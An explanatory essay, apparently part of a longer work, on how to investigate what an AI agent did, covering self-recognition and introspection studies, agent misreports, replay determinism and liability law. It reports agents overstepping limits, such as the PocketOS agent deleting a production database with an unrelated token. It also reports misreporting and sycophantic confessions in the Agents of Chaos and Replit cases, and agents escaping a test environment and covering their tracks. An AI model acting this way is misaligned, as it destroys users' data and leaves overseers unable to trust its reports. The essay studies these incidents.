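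Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing manager shows the April instance the copper order and asks for an explanation, and it replies: "I ordered the wire because stock was low. I should have checked the spending limit first, and I'm sorry." The instance might recall the order because the 3 March session is still in its context. It might have read about the order in the session log or a note. Or it might have neither the session nor a record of it, and be guessing what a purchasing agent like itself would have done. The wording doesn't show which, because a language model produces text that fits its context, and a first-person apology fits an accusation well.

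An answer based on recall deserves the most weight, since the instance has the instructions and tool results that preceded the order, though it can still be wrong about why the order went out. An answer based on a log is only as reliable as the log, which the manager can read. A guess may be a useful hypothesis, but it isn't evidence of what happened on 3 March. One reply can mix all three. "Stock was low" might come from a note, while "I should have checked" assumes the March instance still had a limit to check. So the manager should first find out what text the April instance had in its context when it answered.

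### Do models recognise their own writing?

If the log is gone, the manager might show the April instance the message that came with the order and ask whether it wrote that message. Early research suggested that this could work. In 2024, Panickssery and co-authors asked models to recognise summaries they had written, and several succeeded without special training. Laine and co-authors found the same ability in larger models on a harder task, though success varied with the prompt and the model. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reviews both results.

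*Know Thyself?* (2025) reported much less encouraging results. Models were shown texts written by ten models and asked whether they had written each one. Most were right less than 90% of the time, which is the score a model would get by always answering "no" if the ten had written equal shares of the texts. They did worse on longer texts. Most models rarely answered "yes", even about their own writing. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models did little better than chance.

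If a model denies writing almost every text it is shown, its denials provide almost no evidence about whether it wrote them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model says "not mine" about 97% of the texts it wrote and 99% of the texts it didn't. The likelihood ratio for a denial is then 0.97 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.98, so a denial hardly changes the odds that the model wrote the text.

A model's internal activity may contain more information about authorship than its answers do. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compared models' summaries of news articles, taken from a set of 8,192, with summaries by humans. A simple classifier could separate a model's summaries from the human ones using the model's activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. This worked even when the summaries were very short. But the copper dispute would require separating one AI system's text from another's,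 which is harder than separating AI text from a journalist's.

Researchers can also change a model's answer by altering its activations. *From Implicit to Explicit* (Ackerman et al., 2025) describes a pattern in the activations of a small Llama model that researchers could use to make the model claim or disclaim a text, whoever had written it. A party that runs its own model could in principle do this before letting anyone question it.

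Even perfect self-recognition wouldn't help the manager much, because it would identify the model but not the instance that placed the order. An order with a product code, a quantity and a price also has very little style to recognise, and the signature on it is far better evidence.

### What a model can report about its own processing

If the March session is still in the agent's context, the manager might hope to learn what led to the order, including anything the model never wrote down. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether models have any access to their own internal states. To count as introspection, a model's description of an internal state must be accurate, must change if the state changes, and can't simply be inferred from the model's own earlier output. An instance that knows about the order only from a log fails the last condition,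 because everything it knows about the March instance comes from what that instance wrote and did.

Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a particular word, then added it to the model's activations while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. None of the ordinary Claude models falsely reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Even in the successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected something and named the right word. The model might have made up the rest of its description.

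Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the manager's problem, because it tests whether a model can tell its own act from one that somebody else attributed to it. It works as follows:

1. The model reads a sentence, and the experimenter asks it for the first word that comes to mind.
2. The experimenter writes the model's answer for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread".
3. The experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The model typically replies that it was an accident.
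4. The experimenter repeats the test, but this time adds the activation pattern for "bread" while the model is reading the sentence. The model now often accepts the word as its own.

Lindsey ran this on 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for a different word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the "bread" pattern after the answer. The model therefore seems to check a word against its internal activity from before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and weaker in some other models.

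This gives some support to testimony from an instance that still has the session in its context, since its "I didn't mean to" may draw on more than the visible text. But in the same experiment, when the model accepted "bread", it also invented a reason why the word had come to mind, although the experimenter had chosen it at random. An agent's reason for a $180,000 order could also be false, so it needs checking too. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable. The most capable models in the study did best, so newer ones may be better.

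A new instance may be better able to explain the order if the wholesaler reopens the March session rather than pasting a summary into a fresh conversation. A network's activations depend on its weights and the text it has processed so far. Given the same model and the complete transcript, the network would compute nearly the same activations again, so the new instance would be about as well placed to explain the order as the old one. A summary is different text, so it wouldn't reproduce those activations.

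Models can also report some of their general tendencies. Lindsey describes an experiment in which Plunkett and co-authors trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors. A model might learn to give the price of wire twice as much weight as its delivery date. The models could then state these weights fairly accurately without seeing any of the choices they had made, and further training improved their reports.

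The ability to report a tendency would survive the end of a session, because the tendency is in the model. The April instance might truthfully report that it tends to favour large orders when the price per metre is low. This would better inform its guess about the copper order, but it would still be a guess. Similarly, a person who knows they are impatient can't tell from that whether impatience made them run a particular red light.

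It is unclear how much better a model is at predicting itself than an outsider would be. Binder and co-authors found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it, and took this as a sign that models have privileged access to themselves. Song and co-authors replied that models are good at predicting any model that resembles them, and that a model resembles itself most. Either way, the wholesaler loses much of this advantage if it switches to a different model in late March, since the new model may behave quite differently.

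### When an agent's account doesn't match the system

The clearest way to judge an agent's account of what it did is to compare it with the state of the computer it worked on. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) could make this comparison in *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make a group of OpenClaw agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, stored memory and wide control over their own virtual machines.

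One researcher, Natalie, emailed an agent called Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. She later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after much prompting, and with her approval, it reset its whole email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner lost a working email system, but the reset had affected only Ash's own machine, and the owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

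The next day the owner asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it. The agent published a long account on a social network for AI agents, with the lesson that "Nuclear options work". An investigator who had only that post would wrongly conclude that the agent's drastic step had achieved its aim.

In another test, a researcher posing as a colleague of the owner asked an agent called Jarvis to list all the emails it had received in a twelve-hour window. It listed six. When he asked it to check, it listed 18 and explained the difference. He had no reason to doubt the first list until he asked again.

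Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and didn't try to measure how common they are, so these cases can't show how often agents misreport their work. They do show that an agent can give a wrong account while it still has everything it needs to check that account. If the agent copies the error into its notes, later instances will repeat it.

An agent can also make things sound worse than they are. *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. When the user, Jason Lemkin, asked whether the data could be restored, the agent wrongly replied that this was "impossible in this case". A user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

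### The deleted database and the "confession"

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day, and a copy survives under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

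According to Crane, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It looked for an API token, a key that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete data. The agent used it to send one command to Railway, the company hosting the database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to have gone too.

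Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version, had not checked, and had not read Railway's documentation. It quoted safety rules from its instructions and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane called the reply "the agent on the record, in writing", and headlines around the world called it a confession.

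Whether the agent could recall the deletion depends on whether it answered in the same session, which Crane didn't specify in his post. In its reply, the agent mentioned the mismatched credential and the test version and pointed out that nobody had asked for a deletion, which suggests that the session, or at least a summary of it, was still in its context. But Crane's question could have supplied some of these details, and he didn't publish its exact wording. The safety rules are weaker evidence, because Cursor would normally give its standing instructions to a fresh session as well. So the agent probably had the session in its context, but the published evidence doesn't establish this.

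Even if it did, some parts of the reply deserve more weight than others. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The session log could show whether the agent had opened the documentation first. The claim "I guessed" is much harder to check. The log would support it if the model wrote before the deletion that the command would affect only the test version, but Crane's post includes nothing the model wrote at that stage. Without that, the guess may be a reason the model produced afterwards because it fitted what had happened, like its reason for saying "bread".

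The agent also went further than its evidence when it said it had broken every principle it was given. The rule it quoted at greatest length bans destructive commands in git, a system programmers use to track changes to code. Deleting a database volume is at least as serious, and a sensible agent would have seen that the same caution applied. Still, an investigator should treat the agent's claim as an opinion about the rules.

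The confession is more misleading in what it omits. In it, the agent takes all the blame and doesn't mention that the token allowed far more than PocketOS needed. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older route the agent used deleted the data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. Crane placed most of the blame on Cursor and Railway. Anyone who relied on the confession alone would miss the changes most likely to prevent another deletion.

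Railway had separate disaster backups, and its chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after getting in touch with Crane, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026).

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that the agent's reply reads like a confession, although AI systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation. It adds that agents can be sycophantic, tending to say what will please the user. An angry founder who asks for an explanation is likely to get an apology. When a human employee admits a serious mistake, we tend to believe it partly because they could lose their job by admitting it. An agent takes no such risk, so its admission should count for less.

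### Running the model again

An investigator who doesn't trust the agent's explanation can try a replay, which means giving the same model the exact text it had before it acted and seeing what it does. For the copper order, that text would be the contents of the context window just before 1 p.m. on 3 March. The replay should use the recorded results of each tool call and a dummy signing service, so that the wholesaler doesn't buy another $180,000 of copper.

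The model may not do the same thing twice. Models usually pick each piece of text partly at random from a set of likely ones. An operator can make the model always choose the most likely piece, but the output can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found it inadequate to blame the way graphics chips run many calculations at once, a common explanation among engineers, because a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time.

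Varying server load is the main reason nearly all AI services give inconsistent results, according to research quoted by Willison (2025). A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with demand. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and that order can change the result because computers round as they go.

For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 plus 4 to 1,000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and it rounds 1,000 plus 8 to 1,010. Real systems keep more digits, so the differences are tiny. But when two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore everything it writes afterwards. A stranger's request at lunchtime on 3 March could therefore have affected the wording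 of the wholesaler's order, or even its size.

Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. It then ran one prompt 1,000 times. The standard software produced 80 different answers and the new version produced one, according to a forum summary, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The new version was slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on this work in SGLang, a widely available program for running models. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that rewriting the calculations adds a fixed overhead to the whole system, and that processing requests without varying batches is slower still. They propose checking the output as it is generated instead.

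An exact replay is therefore possible, but only if somebody plans for it. If the March instance ran on ordinary software, an investigator can't recreate the batch in which its requests were processed alongside other customers' requests. The wholesaler would have had to choose the slower software, or a provider that offered it, before 3 March, and keep the full input and settings. The developer must also still offer the old model.

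If exact replay is not possible, an investigator can run the model many times on the same text and count how often it takes the same action. Suppose the model, given the text from 3 March, would place the oversized order 3% of the time. The chance that none of 20 replays would produce the order is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so 20 replays without it would be weak evidence that a thief placed it. With 100 replays, the chance of seeing none falls to about 5%.

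Replays are most useful when the investigator changes part of the text. She could run the model 100 times on the text as it was and 100 times with the $50,000 cap restored. If the oversized order appeared in 30 runs without the cap and in none with it, she would have good evidence that losing the cap made the order much more likely. Wang and colleagues used a similar method when they repeated the lost instruction in their email task. An apology from the April instance couldn't show this, because the instance can't observe what it would have done with different text.

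A replay doesn't reveal the agent's motive. If the model produces the same order from the same text, the investigator learns only that the text was enough to produce it. She can change the text to find which parts caused the order, and that may be all the wholesaler needs to prevent another one. But to say that the agent ordered the wire to please the manager, or because it had decided to ignore him, she would need evidence about what happened inside the model, and current methods for getting a model to report this are unreliable.

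### What the April instance should say about the order

When the manager shows the April instance the signed order, the instance should not confirm or deny placing it based on the order alone. If it has the log, a good answer might be: "The order carries this agent's signature. I have no memory of placing it. According to the session log, a stock report came in before the order, and the spending limit was missing from the context. The log doesn't explain the quantity. My best guess is that the low price per metre influenced it, but I can't confirm that."

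The manager can check each statement in this answer by verifying the signature, reading the log, and testing the guess about the price with a replay. "I ordered too much because I was careless" would sound more responsible but give him less information. The answer also includes the fact that the memory is missing, without which the manager might stop looking for better evidence.

The supplier should get a shorter reply. An apology could look like an admission that the wholesaler owes the money, so the April instance would do better to confirm that it has received the demand and pass it to a person who can investigate.

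Existing instructions to agents only indirectly help a later instance explain what an earlier one did. Anthropic's memory tool includes an instruction to record progress, and OpenClaw prompts an agent to save important information before compaction, as Shapira and colleagues describe. Both instructions are meant to help a later instance continue a task. To help it explain the task too, a developer could tell the agent to note the limits it was working under and, before any large purchase, the reason for it. That reason could still be incomplete or wrong, but the agent couldn't have written it to placate a manager who complained later.

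Developers shouldn't rely on the model to label its own answers, though, because a model can write "I remember" without having the session in its context. The harness supplies the April instance's files and messages, so it could attach a list of them to every explanation. If the list contained nothing from 3 March, the manager would know he was reading a guess.

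## Who bears the loss, and what if the records are missing too?

Someone has to pay for the copper order even if it can be fully explained. The wholesaler probably owes the supplier $180,000, but it also gets the wire. If it can resell the wire for only $150,000, it loses $30,000 and will want to pass that loss on to the firm that built the harness or the company that made the model.

Discussions of AI liability usually distinguish three parties. The developer makes the model, the deployer puts an agent to work, and the user gives it tasks. The wholesaler is both deployer and user, because its own staff run the purchasing agent. A bank that offers an agent to its customers is only the deployer.

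### Negligence, defective products and contracts

Most claims for accidental harm depend on negligence. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused damage as a result. A deployer might be negligent if it gave an agent a key with no spending limit, and a developer might be negligent if it ignored tests in which its model kept losing such limits. If the claimant was careless too, most American courts reduce the award. A court that found the wholesaler 40% to blame would award it $18,000 of the $30,000.

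The wholesaler may not get that far, because American courts generally don't let a business sue in negligence for a purely financial loss when a contract governs the matter. They would be more receptive if the agent had caused physical damage, such as by overheating a warehouse and starting a fire.

In product liability, the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless if the defect arose in manufacturing. For a design defect, American claimants usually have to show that a safer design was feasible, which is close to proving negligence. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

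The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would apply product liability to AI systems. According to Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, claimants could sue a developer for a defective design, a missing warning or a broken promise about the product, or under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. They could rely on circumstantial evidence if such defects ordinarily cause that kind of harm. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system, but could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent.

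A contract has often divided the loss in advance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026), a proposal from a group that campaigns on AI risks, leading developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model. Suppose the wholesaler's contract with the harness firm limits any claim to the past year's fees, which were $6,000. The wholesaler would then recover at most $6,000, even with perfect proof that the harness erased the spending cap. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the Act would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability.

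A stranger whose files the agent deleted never agreed to the $6,000 limit. But that person has to prove negligence or a defect, and the evidence is usually on somebody else's computers.

### "The AI did it on its own"

A company that can't deny what its AI system did may argue that the system itself was responsible. Air Canada came close to arguing this in a dispute with a passenger, Jake Moffatt. After his grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare afterwards. A page on the airline's website ruled this out, and Air Canada refused the refund.

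In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal understood the airline to be arguing, in effect, that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, picks out this passage as one of the two that matter most. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. According to the law firm Lerners, Moffatt had to establish a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, his reliance on it, and a resulting loss. He won about C$812, including interest and fees.

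Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental development of earlier law on automated tools. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. It concerned a statement on the airline's own website, so it leaves open how to treat an agent that acts on other people's systems. Moffatt had also kept a screenshot of the conversation. Without it, he might have struggled to prove what the chatbot told him, regardless of who was responsible for it.

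California has banned the defence by statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. They "may not assert, that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). They may still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and how far others were at fault.

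Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". A claimant still has to prove negligence or another ground for liability. In California, the harness firm couldn't defend itself by saying that the model had bought the wire on its own. It could still argue that a thief placed the order, that the wholesaler was mostly to blame for relying on a line of text, or that nobody could have foreseen such a purchase. The argument about foresight is hard to separate from the banned defense, and courts will have to decide where to draw the line. Juries may be unsympathetic to both. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may see unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards.

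A German court has since rejected a similar excuse. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for AI summaries that had falsely linked two publishers to scams. None of the sources they cited made that link, and the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google had argued that users could check for themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the court accepted neither argument (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Like *Moffatt*, the case was about words that a company published, so neither decision settles who pays when an agent spends money or breaks into a computer.

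### The gap for developers

That question became urgent in 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations' systems, including government websites (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). In one incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and tried to steal data and cover their tracks, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

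The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that legal experts find this requirement hard to apply to an agent acting on its own. It is unclear whether the builder of a model or the business using it should bear the blame. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody would be liable.

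That is too sweeping if it includes civil claims. Paul Ohm, another law professor, told a Senate hearing in September that AI companies could be held accountable in court under both state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices. But he also wanted Congress to make developers strictly liable. The main difficulty with negligence, according to Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, is that reasonable care may not eliminate the risk of an agent harming outsiders. If a developer took every reasonable precaution and the agent still caused harm, the victim would bear the loss.

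Rossini (*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, 2026) likewise finds that gaps remain, especially for model developers. A developer is usually further from the harm than the deployer, who chose the agent's tools and gave it access. The developer can argue that someone else wrote the instructions or changed the software around the model. These arguments are much weaker when an agent escapes from the developer's own tests, because the developer is then also the deployer.

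Two proposals in Congress would change when developers are liable. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to amend the hacking statute. According to 葉, their bill would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. According to Stanciuc, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Neither proposal is law, and the Hawley–Murphy bill wouldn't help the wholesaler, whose agent bought the copper without hacking anything.

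### When neither the agent nor the file remembers

Now suppose the session log, the agent's notes and the AI provider's transcript are all missing. The supplier can still prove its claim, because it has its own copy of the signed order and doesn't need to know why the agent sent it. The wholesaler will find it harder to recover its $30,000, because it must show that the harness dropped the spending cap, and the log was its best evidence.

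Missing records usually hurt whoever has the burden of proof. Without legal rules on record-keeping, a harness firm could improve its legal position by keeping no logs. Legislators and courts have responded by requiring companies to keep records, ordering them to hand records over, and in some cases presuming facts against them when records are missing.

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers for the logs they control.

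An agent that buys copper is almost certainly not high-risk, so none of this would have preserved the wholesaler's log. If the wholesaler also used an agent to decide which self-employed builders could buy on credit, it would have to keep that agent's logs for six months, so they should still exist if a builder complained after 42 days.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has pushed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028. The Omnibus sets the dates at 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also doesn't specify what a civil court should conclude when a log is missing, so a European claimant has to turn to product liability for that.

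### Europe's presumption of a defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains that claimants must still prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between the two. But the directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove.

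Imagine that a retired teacher buys an AI assistant in 2027 to tidy her computer. Her family photographs disappear, and the assistant has no memory of deleting them. Her claim might go like this:

1. She shows the court enough to make the claim plausible. The photographs were there on Monday, the assistant had access to the folder, and on Tuesday they were gone.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets.
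3. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. It does the same if she proves an obvious malfunction, or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
4. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her loss if the loss is typical of that defect.
5. If she still faces excessive difficulty because the technology is so complex, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.
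6. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with evidence that a relative deleted the folder.

The claimant always has to prove the damage herself. But the manufacturer can no longer win just by staying silent. Mondaq's *Radical changes to Europe's product liability rules adopted* notes that a "plausible" claim is enough to obtain evidence and that a "likely" defect can be enough for a presumption.

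According to the directive's preamble, a court should presume that a product is defective if EU or national law requires it to have the means to record its own operation and it lacks them. If a high-risk AI system were built without the logging that Article 12 of the AI Act requires, the defendant would therefore have to rebut a presumption that the system was defective.

A manufacturer that recorded everything and then deleted it may be better off. The duty to disclose covers only evidence it still has, so it can truthfully say it has none. The teacher would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, or on national law about destroying evidence. This weakness matters for agents because their records can expire within weeks.

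The directive wouldn't help the wholesaler either, because it compensates only natural persons. The 2022 draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), already had this limit. A company that bought too much copper has to seek compensation under its contracts.

### Lost evidence in American courts

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. A judge works through these questions in order:

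1. Should the party have kept the information for this lawsuit? The duty begins when a reasonable person would expect litigation.
2. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it?
3. Can anything replace it? If the AI provider has a copy of the log, the rule provides no sanction.
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as letting the other side tell the jury about the missing log.
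5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the evidence? Only then may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

Unless the judge finds that intent, the burden of proof stays with the same party. Before 2015, some courts let juries assume that evidence a party had carelessly lost would have hurt that party's case. The current rule ended this because evidence lost by accident might have helped either side.

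Likelihood ratios show why that makes sense. If a careless company loses 5% of its logs regardless of content, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.05, or 1, so the jury can't infer anything about a log's contents from its absence. If a dishonest company deletes 60% of its damaging logs and accidentally loses 5% of the harmless ones, the ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.05, or 12, and the jury has good reason to suspect that a missing log was damaging.

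In one version of the copper case, the purchasing manager wiped the log on 10 April, four days before the supplier's demand arrived. If he had no reason to expect a dispute, the wholesaler had no duty to keep the log for a lawsuit, and the rule doesn't apply. The rule probably applies if he had received an angry email from the supplier on 9 April. Even then, wiping the log to avoid embarrassment in front of his director differs from wiping it to defeat the supplier in court, though a judge may not believe that embarrassment was his motive.

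A duty to keep records under another law doesn't automatically count as a duty to keep them for a particular lawsuit, so breaking a logging statute wouldn't by itself bring sanctions under Rule 37(e). The rule also covers only information that a party has lost, so it doesn't apply when a company never recorded what its agent did.

### Agents set up to forget

Companies have good reasons to make agents forget. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than they need it. An agent that answers patients' questions shouldn't store every symptom for years in case someone sues. Deleting all transcripts after 30 days is ordinary privacy practice if the company adopted the schedule before any dispute and applies it to everyone.

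Once the wholesaler expects a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting relevant logs, and leaving the same deletion schedule running can count as destruction of evidence. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2020), a federal judge in California decided a trade-secrets case against a company that had kept automatically deleting emails after the lawsuit began and whose staff had switched to disappearing messages. In an antitrust case about its app store, Google had let employees keep using chats that vanished after 24 hours. The judge told the jury in 2023 that it could infer the missing chats would have hurt Google.

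An agent's notes can be lost in a similar way. Suppose a scheduled process clears old entries from the purchasing agent's memory every night, and on 15 April, the day after the supplier's demand, it deletes the note about the copper order as out of date. Nobody chose to delete that note, but somebody at the wholesaler should have switched the process off, and a court would probably find that the wholesaler failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it.

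Article 17 of the GDPR also gives people the right to have a company erase data about them, with exceptions for data that the company is legally obliged to keep or needs for a legal claim. If a builder in dispute with the wholesaler asks it to erase his conversations with its agent, the wholesaler can keep the ones relevant to the dispute, but it can't use the exception to keep everyone's conversations for ever.

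Court orders can worsen the conflict between keeping records and protecting privacy. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to people uninvolved in the case. The duty to keep new chats ended that September.

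A company can avoid much of this conflict by letting investigators see records that its agents can't use. It could remove the builder's details from the agent's notes, so that no later instance reads them, and keep a sealed copy of the log that only its lawyers can open and that expires on a fixed date. A sealed copy can still leak, so the company should keep it for a short time for ordinary conversations and longer for large payments.

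### The copper loss under four rules

Much of the disagreement among reformers is about what a victim should have to prove. The table applies four rules to the wholesaler's $30,000 claim against the harness firm, setting aside the $6,000 limit in their contract.

| Rule | What the wholesaler must prove | If the session log is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | The harness firm was careless, and this caused the overspending | The claim probably fails |
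| Strict liability | The harness caused the overspending | The claim may still fail |
| Compulsory insurance | Whatever the underlying liability rule requires | The insurer can refuse to pay if nobody is liable |
| Presumption against whoever failed to keep logs | The claim is plausible, and the harness firm had a duty to keep the log | The harness firm must prove another cause |

A fault-based rule spares companies that were careful, and *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI disrupts traditional liability less than people assume. But the wholesaler would have to show that the harness firm could have prevented the overspending. The think tank interface notes that this is hard when agents are unpredictable and many firms contributed to them. The wholesaler could use published experiments on compaction to prove that the danger was known, but not that compaction removed the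 cap on 3 March.

Strict liability would remove the need to prove that anyone was careless. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities for which people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took precautions. The comparison suits an agent that might shut down a hospital better than one that buys too much wire, and the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill covers only catastrophic harm. Strict liability also wouldn't settle disputes about what happened. Without a log, the harness firm can claim that a thief used the key, or that the manager had never set a cap.

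Claimants are helped somewhat if they don't have to work out which company caused the problem. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026), courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. A victim could then collect the full amount from one of them, and the companies would divide it according to what each contributed to the harm. This is fairest to outsiders. The wholesaler, though, is itself a deployer, and the obvious reply to its claim is that it could have set a firm limit in the signing service.

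If insurance were compulsory, the supplier could collect from the wholesaler's insurer even if the wholesaler went bankrupt, and the insurer might refuse to cover an agent without logs and spending limits. But Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that nobody can sue has little to insure against. A no-fault fund wouldn't depend on liability, because it would pay victims whether or not anyone was to blame. It would suit injured people better than companies with too much copper, because if it covered business losses, any company could ask it to pay for a purchase it regretted.

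The law can deal with missing records directly by adopting a presumption against whoever failed to keep logs. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose or preserve evidence about high-risk AI, and presume that companies that disobeyed had been careless, but the European Commission withdrew it. Srinivasan (2026) argues that policymakers should require systems that make AI actions traceable, and do so before courts have to improvise after harm occurs.

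In the copper case, the result would depend on who should have kept the log. If the harness firm hosted it and let it expire after 30 days despite a duty to keep it for six months, the firm would have to show that something else caused the overspending. If the purchasing manager deleted the log, the presumption would work against the wholesaler, whose claim would fail.

This rule seems to fit agents best, because the companies that run the software can record what it does cheaply and victims can't record it at all. But it has drawbacks. A small firm that accidentally loses a log might pay for something it didn't cause, and a nervous one might store far too much personal data. A company could also keep a complete, intact log that is false. Legislators could reduce these problems by limiting the duty to consequential actions such as large payments, setting how long it lasts, and requiring a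 copy outside the company's control. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a US bill that would make companies preserve forensic records, including model weights, to help investigators after certain incidents. That is useful only if the agent was already keeping records when the incident happened.

### Blame without control

All four rules put the cost on companies, but inside a company the blame may fall on the person whose name is on the paperwork. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) takes its title from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who compared the human nearest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone. The person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

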